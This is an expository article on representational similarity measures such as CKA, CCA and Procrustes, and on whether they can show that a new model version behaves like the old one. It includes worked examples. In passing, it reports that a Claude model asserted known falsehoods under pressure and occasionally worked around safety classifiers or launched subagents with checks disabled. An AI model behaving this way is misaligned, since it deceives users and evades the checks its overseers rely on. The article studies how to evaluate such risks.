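# Representational similarity measures as predictors of behavioral continuity between AI models

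## What is compared when one model version is used as evidence about the next

Representational similarity measures compare the inner workings of two neural networks. A researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, records the numbers that their internal units produce, and calculates how closely the two sets of numbers agree. Neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers have all built such measures. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that they often did so without knowing of one another's work. Scientists usually use these measures to compare a network with a brain or to follow how a network learns. The measures might also be useful in AI safety, where a developer about to release a new version of a model wants evidence that it will behave like the old one.

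When a new model version (the successor) is released, the old one (the predecessor) already has a record of test results, monitoring logs, and months of use by people who would have noticed trouble. For the successor, there is only what its developer could find out before release. Developers already use some of the predecessor's record as evidence about the successor. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), which deals mainly with the company's language model Claude Opus 4, set conditions under which the same analysis would cover a later model. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls this kind of reasoning the "continuity argument". Heavy use of earlier models had turned up no sign that they were coherently pursuing dangerous goals, so Anthropic's way of building models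 probably does not tend to produce such goals, and the next model probably lacks them too. Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from the predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

Five months later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the core of its August risk argument still largely applied to the new model. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. An overall risk argument can evidently still apply to a new version even when a particular behavior has changed.

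The continuity argument rests on a shared way of making models. Internal similarity would be a different ground, and it has an obvious appeal, since nobody has to guess which details of training matter if one can look at the two models directly. Spelled out, the reasoning is a chain of four claims:

1. On the inputs chosen for the comparison, the two models' activations are similar.
2. Hence the two models carry out similar computations.
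3. Hence they behave similarly in general, including on inputs that nobody compared.
4. Hence they also behave similarly in the rare situations that matter most for safety.

Only the claim about activations is a measurement, and the rest are inferences. Even the measurement can mislead if it ignores a difference that matters. Two models can produce matching activations at one layer but use them differently afterwards. They can also compute similarly on familiar inputs but not on unusual ones, or agree on nearly all requests but differ on one in a hundred thousand.

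### Layers, activations and the representation table

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit (or neuron) for a given input. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the network as a composition of functions, one per layer. Feeding n inputs through the functions up to a chosen layer and recording the output gives that layer's representation, a table with n rows and d columns, where d is the number of units in the layer. Each row holds the activations of all the layer's units for one input, and each column holds one unit's activations across all the inputs.

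With 1,000 prompts and a layer of 4,096 units, the table has about four million entries, and each layer of each model has its own table. Language models produce activations for every token (a fragment of text) in a prompt, so the researcher must also decide which token's activations go into each row, or whether to average them.

Both models receive the same inputs, so row 17 in both tables corresponds to the same prompt. The columns generally do not match up this way, and much of the technical work on similarity measures addresses this problem.

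The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of measure. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention a study of BERT, an early language model, in which the same neurons seemed to encode song titles on one dataset and dates of historical events on another. They also describe how natural photographs can hide the difference between a vision system that relies on shape and one that relies on texture, because shape and texture go together in ordinary pictures. A thousand everyday chat prompts might similarly hide a difference between two language models if none of the prompts separates the considerations on which the models differ. A similarity score therefore depends on the layer and the inputs used for the comparison, as well as on the two models.

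### Similar inside, similar outside

Representational similarity measures compare the tables just described, while functional similarity measures compare the models' outputs or how well they do at a task. An image classifier's outputs also form a table, with one column per class, but these columns have fixed meanings, so if the third column stands for "cat" in one model, it does in the other too. Klabunde and colleagues use this to show why the two kinds of measure are not interchangeable. Most representational measures ignore the order of the columns, which is sensible when the numbering of units is arbitrary. But a measure that ignored column order in the outputs would rate two classifiers as equivalent even if they assigned full confidence to different classes.

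Functional similarity between language models can mean anything from predicting the same next token to refusing requests or inventing citations at equal rates. Behavioral continuity, at the demanding end of that range, requires the successor to do what the predecessor did, at similar rates and in similar situations.

Similarity in hidden activations and similarity in outputs can vary independently. The simplest examples are two-layer networks with no nonlinearity, which *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies. In these networks, an input x produces hidden activations h = W₁x and an output y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations to QW₁x but leaves every output the same, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. The paper uses this freedom to choose weights whose hidden activations draw an elephant when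 plotted, in a network that still solves its task with the least possible error. It is also possible to change the outputs while keeping the hidden activations identical, by changing only W₂.

Someone arguing from an old model version to a new one should worry most about versions with identical internal representations but different outputs. Different representations with the same outputs would only make a safe successor look doubtful. Klabunde and colleagues describe the relation as one-sided. If two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the last layer alone accounts for the gap, but a high representational similarity score does not guarantee similar outputs. They conclude that one cannot in general expect representational and output measures to correlate. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches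 a contrary result by defining representational similarity strictly enough to guarantee functional similarity, though the scores in common use may not measure anything so strict.

Internal similarity can still be useful evidence despite these counterexamples. Muttenthaler and colleagues agree that similar representations don't guarantee similar outputs, but they add that what a system represents early on constrains what it will learn to output, and that learning to produce an output shapes the representations in turn. The counterexamples show what is possible, but how often such cases occur between actual model versions is an empirical question.

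### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and how often

"Behavior" in the third claim covers two things that need separating. A capability, in the plain wording of Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, is what a system can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. More capability never hurts, so they model the chance of success on a task as a curve that only rises with ability θ:

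P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the curve climbs, and σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a hill over a band of acceptable values from b₁ to b₂:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

The factor A scales the maximum to 1. One example is a system that prefers red and has to choose the pot with more money in it. A slight preference for red is enough to make it choose wrongly if the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, but it takes a strong preference if the blue pot holds $200. Both choices require only the ability to tell which of two numbers is larger.

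Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families toward one pole or the other of four such propensities, and found that propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone. Two versions with the same benchmark scores can therefore differ in propensities that matter to a safety reviewer. The prompts shifted these propensities without changing the models' weights. If an instruction at the start of a conversation can have that much effect, then comparing versions on inputs that lack the instructions found in real use may provide little evidence about how they behave when given those instructions.

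The other complication is that some behaviors are rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give safe answers throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. In Anthropic's internal monitoring, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launched subordinate agents with such checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If a behavior occurs in one completion in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will contain no instance of it about 90% of the time. A successor five times as prone to it would still show no instance in about 60% of such samples. In those cases the representation table has no row recorded during the behavior, and a score that averages over rows would barely change if the table had one.

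Jones and colleagues approach the same problem using outputs. They estimate the probability that each test query elicits the unwanted behavior, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries. Activations might add a trace of the disposition on ordinary inputs, before the behavior ever appears. That possibility is the main reason to look inside the model for evidence about rare behavior, but it is also the least certain step in the argument.

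### Three kinds of version pair

What a researcher can compare depends on how the successor came about.

Two model versions are most closely related when the newer one is fine-tuned from the older one's weights. The successor starts as an exact copy of its predecessor, and training then makes small changes to it. Unit 512 of layer 20 in the new model developed from the same unit in the old one, so a researcher can match the two models' activations unit by unit, subtract one set from the other, and see which units changed. Every other comparison method also works here. However, shared ancestry makes high similarity likely whatever the fine-tuning did to behavior, so a high score is weaker evidence of behavioral continuity than it seems.

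A successor may instead come from a new training run with the same number of layers and units but new random starting weights. The tables then have the same shape, but their columns no longer correspond. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with two small networks trained on the same elliptical-boundary task. Both reached an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden neuron divides the plane along a line, and the lines of same-numbered neurons in the two networks differed in position and direction. Subtracting one table from the other would therefore be meaningless. The researcher needs a measure that first allows for reordering or rotation, and has to decide how much of this kind of difference to ignore. Layers can still be paired by number, at least as a first guess.

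If the new model has a different architecture, its layers may differ in number and width from the old model's, so the tables of activations have different numbers of columns. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) note in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that when models differ substantially, it may be unclear which layers correspond. If the new model also splits text into tokens differently, the rows may not match either, and it is safer to compare whole prompts than single tokens. The models can still be compared through their inputs, for instance by checking whether two prompts that the old model represents similarly are also represented similarly by the new one.

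Representational similarity measures cover only the network, so they miss differences in behavior that come from the rest of the system the public uses. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, so their activations on a given input should match entirely. But Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards, and on most interfaces the requests they flag go to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user with a cybersecurity question can therefore get quite different treatment from the two.

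### A score or a list of differences

Lindsey and colleagues sort past work on comparing networks partly by the size of what is compared. Some methods compare entire representations and usually produce a single number. These include CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance, whose formulas are in the next section. Stitching also compares entire representations, by feeding one model's activations into the later layers of another to test whether those layers still work. Other methods identify individual neurons or features (directions in the activations that represent a recognizable concept) that the two models share.

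Model diffing is the search for individual differences between successive versions of a model. It resembles software review, where a reviewer reads only the lines that have changed since the last release. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018, and their tool for it is the crosscoder, a network that learns one dictionary of features for both models. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* also notes a narrower usage that covers only the changes fine-tuning makes inside a model.

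A similarity score of 0.98 means that little has changed by that measure, but it doesn't show whether the remaining difference involves punctuation or honesty. A list of differences could show this if it were complete and people could read it, but neither is assured. In their first trial, which compared a Claude model before and after fine-tuning, Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the features that belonged to only one of the two versions.

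## How CCA, CKA, Procrustes and related measures turn activations into a score

The measures that produce a single number all start from two tables of activations with matching rows. They differ mainly in which mismatches between the tables affect the result. If some directions in the activations have grown stronger relative to others, CCA still gives a perfect score, but CKA and Procrustes distance both register a difference. A change to the activations that leaves a score unaltered is called an invariance of that score. Invariances matter when the score is used as evidence about behavior, because a difference that doesn't affect the score may be the one that makes the successor model act differently. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes the point that a rise in one score does not show agreement in every respect, because each score preserves only some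 of the relations in the data.

### Centering and a four-input example

The first step is usually to center the activations. For each unit, the researcher averages its activation over all the comparison inputs and subtracts that average from every entry in the unit's column, leaving the unit's deviation from its average on each input. Without centering, a unit that always sits at 5 could dominate the products calculated later because of its large constant value, even though it carries no information about which input the model is processing. The next layer could in any case cancel a constant offset by adjusting its own constant term. However, centering hides any shift common to all inputs. If fine-tuning added the same vector to the activations on every prompt, the centered tables before and after would be identical.

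Some researchers also standardize the overall size of the table, usually measured by the Frobenius norm, ‖X‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, center each representation and then divide it by this norm, so that every table has a norm of 1 before comparison.

An example small enough to work by hand shows where the scores differ. X and Y are the older and newer models' representations, each with four inputs and two units.

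| Input | X, unit 1 | X, unit 2 | Y, unit 1 | Y, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

In both models, unit 1 separates input 1 from input 2, and unit 2 separates input 3 from input 4. The only difference is that the first distinction is three times as strong in Y. Every column averages zero, so centering changes nothing. The squared sizes are ‖X‖² = 4 and ‖Y‖² = 20.

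### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a classical statistical technique for finding weighted sums of units that rise and fall together in two models. Take a list of weights w for the units of X and another, v, for the units of Y. The sums Xw and Yv each have one value per input. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any choice of weights can achieve:

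ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv)

The second, ρ₂, is the highest correlation available to weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the narrower table runs out of directions. All of these correlations lie between 0 and 1, and the usual score is their average over the d units of the narrower layer:

CCA(X, Y) = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_d) / d

Nobody has to search for the weights by trial and error. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the calculation. It begins by whitening each representation, which means recombining and rescaling the units until they are uncorrelated with one another and all vary equally. The next step is to compute the covariance of each whitened unit in one model with each whitened unit in the other. The canonical correlations are the singular values of the resulting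 matrix, that is, the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. In symbols, the matrix is

A^(−1/2) · C · B^(−1/2)

where A and B hold the covariances among each model's own units, and C holds the covariances between the two models.

Whitening removes the only difference in the example by shrinking Y's first unit to the size of its second. The activations 3, −3, 0, 0 correlate perfectly with 1, −1, 0, 0, and the second units match exactly, so both canonical correlations and the CCA score are 1.

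*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) brought CCA to the comparison of deep networks. It treats a neuron as the list of its activations over a dataset, and a layer as the subspace those lists span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Two layers count as equivalent if the units of each can be written as weighted sums of the other's units. The paper compared two small networks that had learned the same toy task from different random starting weights. Their most active neurons looked quite different, but the leading directions that the method found were almost identical apart from their sign.

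Plain CCA has a weakness that they set out to fix. It gives every direction an equal vote, so a direction holding a millionth of the variance, which may be nothing but noise, counts as much as the strongest one. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), has three steps:

1. Find the principal components of each representation, the directions ranked by how much of the activations' variance lies along them, and keep enough of them to hold 99% of the variance.
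2. Run CCA on the two reduced representations.
3. Average the canonical correlations.

Raghu and colleagues found some evidence that most directions in a layer's activations are dispensable. An image classifier kept nearly the same accuracy when they restricted the activations of one 512-unit layer to the 25 leading directions from SVCCA.

In the four-input example, Y's first component holds 18/20 of the variance, or 90%, so the 99% rule keeps both components and SVCCA again gives 1. Multiplying the first column by ten instead of three raises the share to 200/202, just over 99%, and the rule drops the second component. The score is still 1 because it now averages over only the remaining direction, so losing the distinction between inputs 3 and 4 does not lower it. When interpreting an SVCCA score, it therefore helps to know how many components were kept in each model.

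Morcos and colleagues preferred to keep all the directions and weight them. They had compared a layer at many points in training with its final state, and found that many canonical correlations went on changing long after the network's performance had settled. They took the unsettled directions to be noise that the task did not need, which would make a plain average understate how similar two networks are. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

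PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's units that CCA found, xⱼ is the column for unit j of X, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. hᵢ gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the activity of X's units. In a synthetic test with a known shared signal, the plain average fell as Morcos and colleagues added unshared noise dimensions. SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA stayed largely steady. In the four-input example the weights have no effect, because any weighted average of two 1s is 1.

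The weights come from X alone, so PWCCA(X, Y) and PWCCA(Y, X) usually differ. If X is the predecessor in a version pair, a direction that was weak in X gets little weight even if training has made it prominent in the successor. Someone worried about new behavior should therefore compute the score in both directions.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare models without matching their units. For each model, they first measure how similar its activations are on every pair of inputs. The product XXᵀ (ᵀ swaps rows and columns) is a table with one row and one column per input, and entry (i, j) is large when the model's activations on inputs i and j point in the same direction. YYᵀ is the corresponding table for the other model. Both tables are n by n, however many units the two layers have, so the researcher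 can compare them entry by entry.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) multiplies the matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the sizes of the two tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

The result lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when the two tables are the same up to a constant factor. The formula has a second form, because the sum on top always equals ‖YᵀX‖²:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

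YᵀX has one entry for each pair of units, one from Y and one from X, and the entry is large when the two units vary together over the inputs. Comparing how two models relate the inputs to one another is therefore equivalent to comparing their units with each other. In practice, people use whichever form has the smaller tables.

Both calculations give 40 in the example. In XXᵀ, each input has similarity 1 with itself, inputs 1 and 2 have similarity −1, as do inputs 3 and 4, and all other pairs have 0. In YYᵀ, the entries for inputs 1 and 2 are 9 and −9, and the other entries are the same as in XXᵀ. The sum of products is 4 × 9 + 4 × 1 = 40, and the sizes of XXᵀ and YYᵀ are √8 and √328. The second calculation uses YᵀX, which has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the sum of squares is 6² + 2² = 40.

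CKA = 40 / (√8 × √328) ≈ 0.78

So the change that CCA erased costs more than a fifth of the CKA score. Kornblith and colleagues explain the difference by writing both scores in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the patterns over inputs that belong to the components of X and Y, each scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the amounts of variance they hold. The mean squared canonical correlation is a plain average of the squared overlaps ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩². In CKA, each overlap has the weight λᵢμⱼ:

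CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

CKA is therefore a kind of CCA that gives more weight to components with more variance. In the example, the first component contributes 36 of the 40 points in the numerator.

Kornblith and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and to an index of Tucker's from 1951. They also tried a nonlinear version, which replaces each inner product with exp(−distance²/2σ²), so that a small σ emphasizes pairs of inputs that lie close together. The two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and researchers generally use the linear one.

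Unrelated representations score above 0 on linear CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the expected score for two independent representations rises with the ratio of units to inputs. For two tables of random noise, each with 1,000 rows (inputs) and 4,096 columns (units), it is about 0.8. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions than noise does, which lowers this chance score, but a raw score of 0.8 is still hard to interpret without knowing the chance score for those activations. Gröger and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly shuffling the rows of one table, so that the inputs no longer correspond, and recomputing the score each time. They also warn against reporting the best match among all pairs of layers, since the highest chance score rises with the number of pairs. Klabunde and colleagues mention another remedy, a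 corrected estimator that removes the upward bias. This correction is especially important when units outnumber inputs.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance keeps the idea of matching the two representations directly, but permits only rotations and reflections. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* credits the method to Schönemann (1966). The task is to turn X as a rigid body until it lies as close as possible to Y, and then to measure what mismatch remains:

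D²(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖², over all rotations and reflections Q

The minimum has an exact solution. Expanding the square gives the size of XQ, the size of Y and a cross term. A rotation cannot change the size of X, so the first part is just ‖X‖², and only the cross term depends on Q. The best rotation makes that term equal to the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. This sum is the nuclear norm, written ‖XᵀY‖∗, and so

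D²(X, Y) = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

In the example, the singular values of XᵀY are 6 and 2, so the squared distance is 4 + 20 − 2 × 8 = 8. This number depends on the overall size of the activations. Ding and colleagues remove that dependence by dividing each table by its norm, which changes the formula to 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖∗, with a range of 0 to 2. The nuclear norm is then 8 / (2 × √20) ≈ 0.894, and the squared distance is about 0.21. No rotation reduces the distance here, because rotating the axes cannot undo a stretch along one of them.

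Procrustes is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. Papers report it in different forms, so figures from two papers may not be comparable. Ding and colleagues use the squared distance. Gröger and colleagues turn the unsquared distance into a similarity by dividing it by ‖Y‖ and subtracting the result from 1. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) rotates one representation onto the other and then reports the average correlation between matching units, adding empty columns to the narrower table when the widths differ.

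Unlike CKA, the unsquared distance is guaranteed to obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from a model's first version to its third cannot exceed the distance from first to second plus that from second to third. A developer could use this to put an upper bound on how far representations have drifted over several releases, provided that the layer and comparison inputs stayed the same.

Procrustes and CKA use the same singular values. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA sums their squares while Procrustes sums the values themselves, so weak directions count for more in Procrustes. In the example, with singular values of 6 and 2, the weaker direction contributes a tenth of the CKA total but a quarter of the Procrustes total.

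Suppose Y's second unit keeps its size but now separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4, instead of input 3 from input 4. Y has then lost half of what the older model distinguished. CKA falls only from 0.78 to 0.70. The squared Procrustes distance rises from 0.21 to 0.66, and CCA drops from 1 to 0.5 because one canonical correlation is now 1 and the other is 0. CCA is therefore very sensitive to replacing a direction, although it was the least sensitive of the three to stretching one.

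CKA and Procrustes do agree when linear CKA is close to 1. *Contravariance Theory* proves that the mismatch after the best rotation and one overall rescaling must then be small, and that one representation must be a good linear predictor of the other. But linear prediction can also be good when CKA is much lower, as in the example.

### Similarity analysis and nearest neighbors

The remaining two measures, like CKA, compare how each model arranges the inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in 2008. For each model, the researcher calculates how dissimilar every pair of inputs is, which gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers per model, and then correlates the two lists. The correlation often uses only the ranks of the numbers:

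RSA(X, Y) = rank correlation of the pairwise dissimilarities in X with those in Y

The RSA score depends heavily on the choice of dissimilarity measure. With straight-line distance in the four-input example, inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart in X, as are inputs 3 and 4, and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. In Y, inputs 1 and 2 are 6 apart, inputs 3 and 4 are still 2 apart, and the other pairs are 3.16 apart. Of the two pairs that were most distant in X, one is still the most distant in Y and the other is now the nearest. These effects cancel exactly, so the rank correlation is 0. With cosine distance, which uses only the angle between two rows, the rank correlation is 1 because stretching unit 1 changes none of the angles in this example.

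Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a third option, 1 minus the correlation between two rows. Computing the correlation involves subtracting each row's average over the units. A rotation can change that average, and therefore the correlation, even though it preserves the distance and angle between the rows. Klabunde and colleagues therefore correctly list the original form of RSA as sensitive to rotation, whereas Wu and colleagues describe RSA with the same dissimilarity as unaffected by it. Wu and colleagues also cite a proof that RSA and linear CKA become mathematically equivalent with suitable centering.

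Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap uses less of the geometry. For each input, the researcher lists the k inputs whose activations lie closest to it in one model, does the same in the other model, and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is the average shared fraction, where N_X(i) is the list for input i in X:

Overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 2 in the example, inputs 1 and 2 have the same two neighbors, inputs 3 and 4, in both models. Input 3's neighbors in X are inputs 1 and 2. In Y, its nearest neighbor is input 4, and inputs 1 and 2 tie for second, so it keeps one of its two neighbors. Input 4 also keeps one of two. The average overlap is 0.75, only slightly above the 0.67 expected for unrelated representations. Gröger and colleagues show that this baseline is k/(n − 1), so it is close to zero with thousands of inputs and a small k, and it does not depend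 on the width of the layers.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank such scores by how much information they use about the distances between inputs. Neighbor overlap depends only on the order of the distances from each input, while linear CKA depends on the distances themselves, up to a common factor. If training stretched the distances unevenly without changing their order, the neighbor lists would stay the same, but CKA could fall. Shi and colleagues also show that the meaning of k depends on the number of inputs. Adding inputs without changing k brings the neighbors nearer, which makes the comparison finer, so the overlap can drop even though neither model has changed. A neighbor score should therefore be reported with both k and the number of inputs.

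Neighbor overlap has a practical advantage for comparing versions because it produces a separate score for each input. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers can inspect these scores before averaging them. A reviewer could read the prompts whose neighbors changed most. For example, a request whose neighbors used to be requests for dangerous information might now have harmless questions as neighbors. That change would be worth investigating, but an average over ten thousand prompts would hide it.

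### What each score ignores

The table below lists the three invariances on which the measures differ most, along with each measure's value for the tripled unit. "Counted" means the change can alter the score.

| Score | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Unit 1 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | 1 |
| SVCCA | ignored | ignored | ignored only if trimming keeps the same subspace | 1 |
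| PWCCA | counted | ignored | counted | 1 |
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | counted | 0.78 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | ignored | counted | counted | 8 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, normalized | ignored | ignored | counted | 0.21 |
| RSA, straight-line distance and ranks | ignored | ignored | counted | 0 |
| RSA, cosine distance and ranks | ignored | ignored | counted | 1 |
| RSA, correlation distance and ranks | counted | ignored | counted | 1 |
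| Neighbor overlap, k = 2, straight-line distance | ignored | ignored | counted | 0.75 |

With PWCCA, rotating or remixing X's units changes the weights αᵢ, and so changes X's score against another representation. But comparing X with a remixed copy of itself still gives 1, because every canonical correlation is 1, so PWCCA is no better than plain CCA at detecting a stretched direction.

A rotation mixes units while preserving every distance and angle between inputs. For example, rotating X by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to all four inputs instead of two. The singular values of the cross-product stay at 2 and 2, CCA and CKA are both 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

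Researchers wanted the measures to be invariant to rotation because the order of a network's units is arbitrary, and reordering them is a special case of rotation. Kornblith and colleagues add that if a network's random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, training on rotated activations leads to the same range of outcomes as training on the originals. Two independent training runs may therefore differ by a rotation by chance.

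That argument is much weaker when the successor is a fine-tuned copy of its predecessor. The units already correspond, and the later layers' weights are tuned to particular directions. If fine-tuning rotated one layer's activations and the later layers did not adapt, the outputs could change completely while CKA stayed at 1. For such a pair, it makes sense to also compute the difference ‖X − Y‖² without alignment. After normalization, the 45-degree turn gives a value of 0.59, while Procrustes gives 0. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a version of Procrustes that allows only a reordering of units, which suits separately trained models when the individual units matter.

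**Uniform scaling.** The overall size of a layer's activations often seems arbitrary, since many networks rescale them from layer to layer. Kornblith and colleagues assume that a good score should ignore it. Near the output, however, size can affect how often a model gives a particular answer. Suppose the last layer gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the activations double and the final weights stay the same, the scores become 4 and 2, and the probabilities 88% and 12%. The model now gives the second answer less than half as often, yet CKA between the original and doubled activations is exactly 1. Behavioral continuity requires similar rates, so a comparison of model versions should report activation sizes alongside any score that ignores them.

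**Invertible linear maps** include rotations, but they can also stretch some directions and squeeze others without losing information. The case for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo such a map in its own weights, as in Braun and colleagues' two-layer networks. Raghu and colleagues relied on this to compare layers and architectures whose units have no natural correspondence.

In the example, CCA gives 1 whether or not the next layer adjusts to the change in unit 1. If the next layer divides its weight on unit 1 by three, the old behavior is restored exactly. If it keeps its old weight, unit 1 counts three times as much in the model's decisions. Suppose unit 1 tracks how urgently a user is asking and unit 2 tracks whether the request is dangerous. The model that keeps the old weight is then much more easily swayed by urgency.

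Kornblith and colleagues also prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, any similarity score that is unchanged by all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 units, every canonical correlation would typically be 1 even for two unrelated models, because linear combinations of the units can reproduce any pattern of values across the prompts. Using many tokens from each prompt provides more inputs, but tokens from the same text are far from independent.

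The other objection is that the strength of a direction carries information. Networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, and they learn strong directions first. To test whether this mattered in practice, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts and looked for each layer's best match in the other copies. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for mean CCA, 9.9% for SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. The gap was much smaller with Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, where all the measures they tried did reasonably well.

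Wu and colleagues got a compatible result when they used 35 vision models to test which measures best separate model families that differ in architecture or training method. RSA and linear CKA separated the families most clearly, and unrestricted linear prediction of one model from another did less well. In both tests, scores that count stretching as a difference did better. But recognizing corresponding layers or model families is easier than detecting a change in behavior between two versions of the same model.

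*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* relates the measures' invariances by treating each score as an estimate of how well one representation can be reconstructed from the other with a permitted kind of map. In comparisons of simple fully connected image networks, reconstruction by rotation and uniform scaling explained most of the variation in CKA (R² = 0.937) and RSA (0.912), but less in SVCCA (0.650). The four-input example fits this interpretation. Rotation and scaling recover 80% of X's variance from Y, close to the CKA of 0.78, while an unrestricted linear map recovers all of it, in line with the CCA of 1. Two versions will therefore look more alike under a measure that permits more flexible maps.

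All of these measures use only the two recorded tables. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) object to similarity scores on this ground in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. Because the researcher does not run the models again after recording the activations, the scores cannot show how either model would respond to altered inputs.

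## Changes the scores miss and changes they exaggerate

Even as summaries of two recorded tables of activations, the scores can understate or exaggerate a change. CKA can stay close to 1 after a layer has lost information needed for a task. It can also drop almost to 0 because the activations for a single input have moved in a direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network.

### Weak directions

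One case simple enough to solve exactly explains most of the misses. Suppose two models have the same principal components and differ only in the strength of each, so that their activation matrices are X = USVᵀ and Y = UTVᵀ. The columns of U are patterns over the inputs, the columns of V are the matching directions among the units, and S and T are diagonal matrices of singular values, s₁, s₂, … and t₁, t₂, …. Each singular value measures the strength of the activations along one component, and its square is proportional to the variance there.

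The patterns in U are uncorrelated and have length 1, so YᵀX simplifies to V(TS)Vᵀ, whose singular values are the products sᵢtᵢ. Substituting these into the formulas for linear CKA and squared Procrustes distance gives

CKA(X, Y) = Σ sᵢ²tᵢ² / (√Σsᵢ⁴ √Σtᵢ⁴)

D²(X, Y) = Σsᵢ² + Σtᵢ² − 2Σsᵢtᵢ = Σ(sᵢ − tᵢ)²

Whitening removes any difference between nonzero strengths, so every canonical correlation is 1.

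Ding and colleagues use this case to explain why the three measures disagree. Singular values enter CKA's sums to the fourth power, so a component ten times as strong as another counts 10,000 times as much. Procrustes sums squared differences, so the same percentage change counts only 100 times as much in the stronger component.

Take an older model with singular values of 10 and 1, and a newer one with 10 and 0. The newer model has lost a direction that held about 1% of the variance (1 part in 101), and CKA barely changes:

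CKA = (10² × 10²) / (√(10⁴ + 1) × √10⁴) ≈ 0.99995

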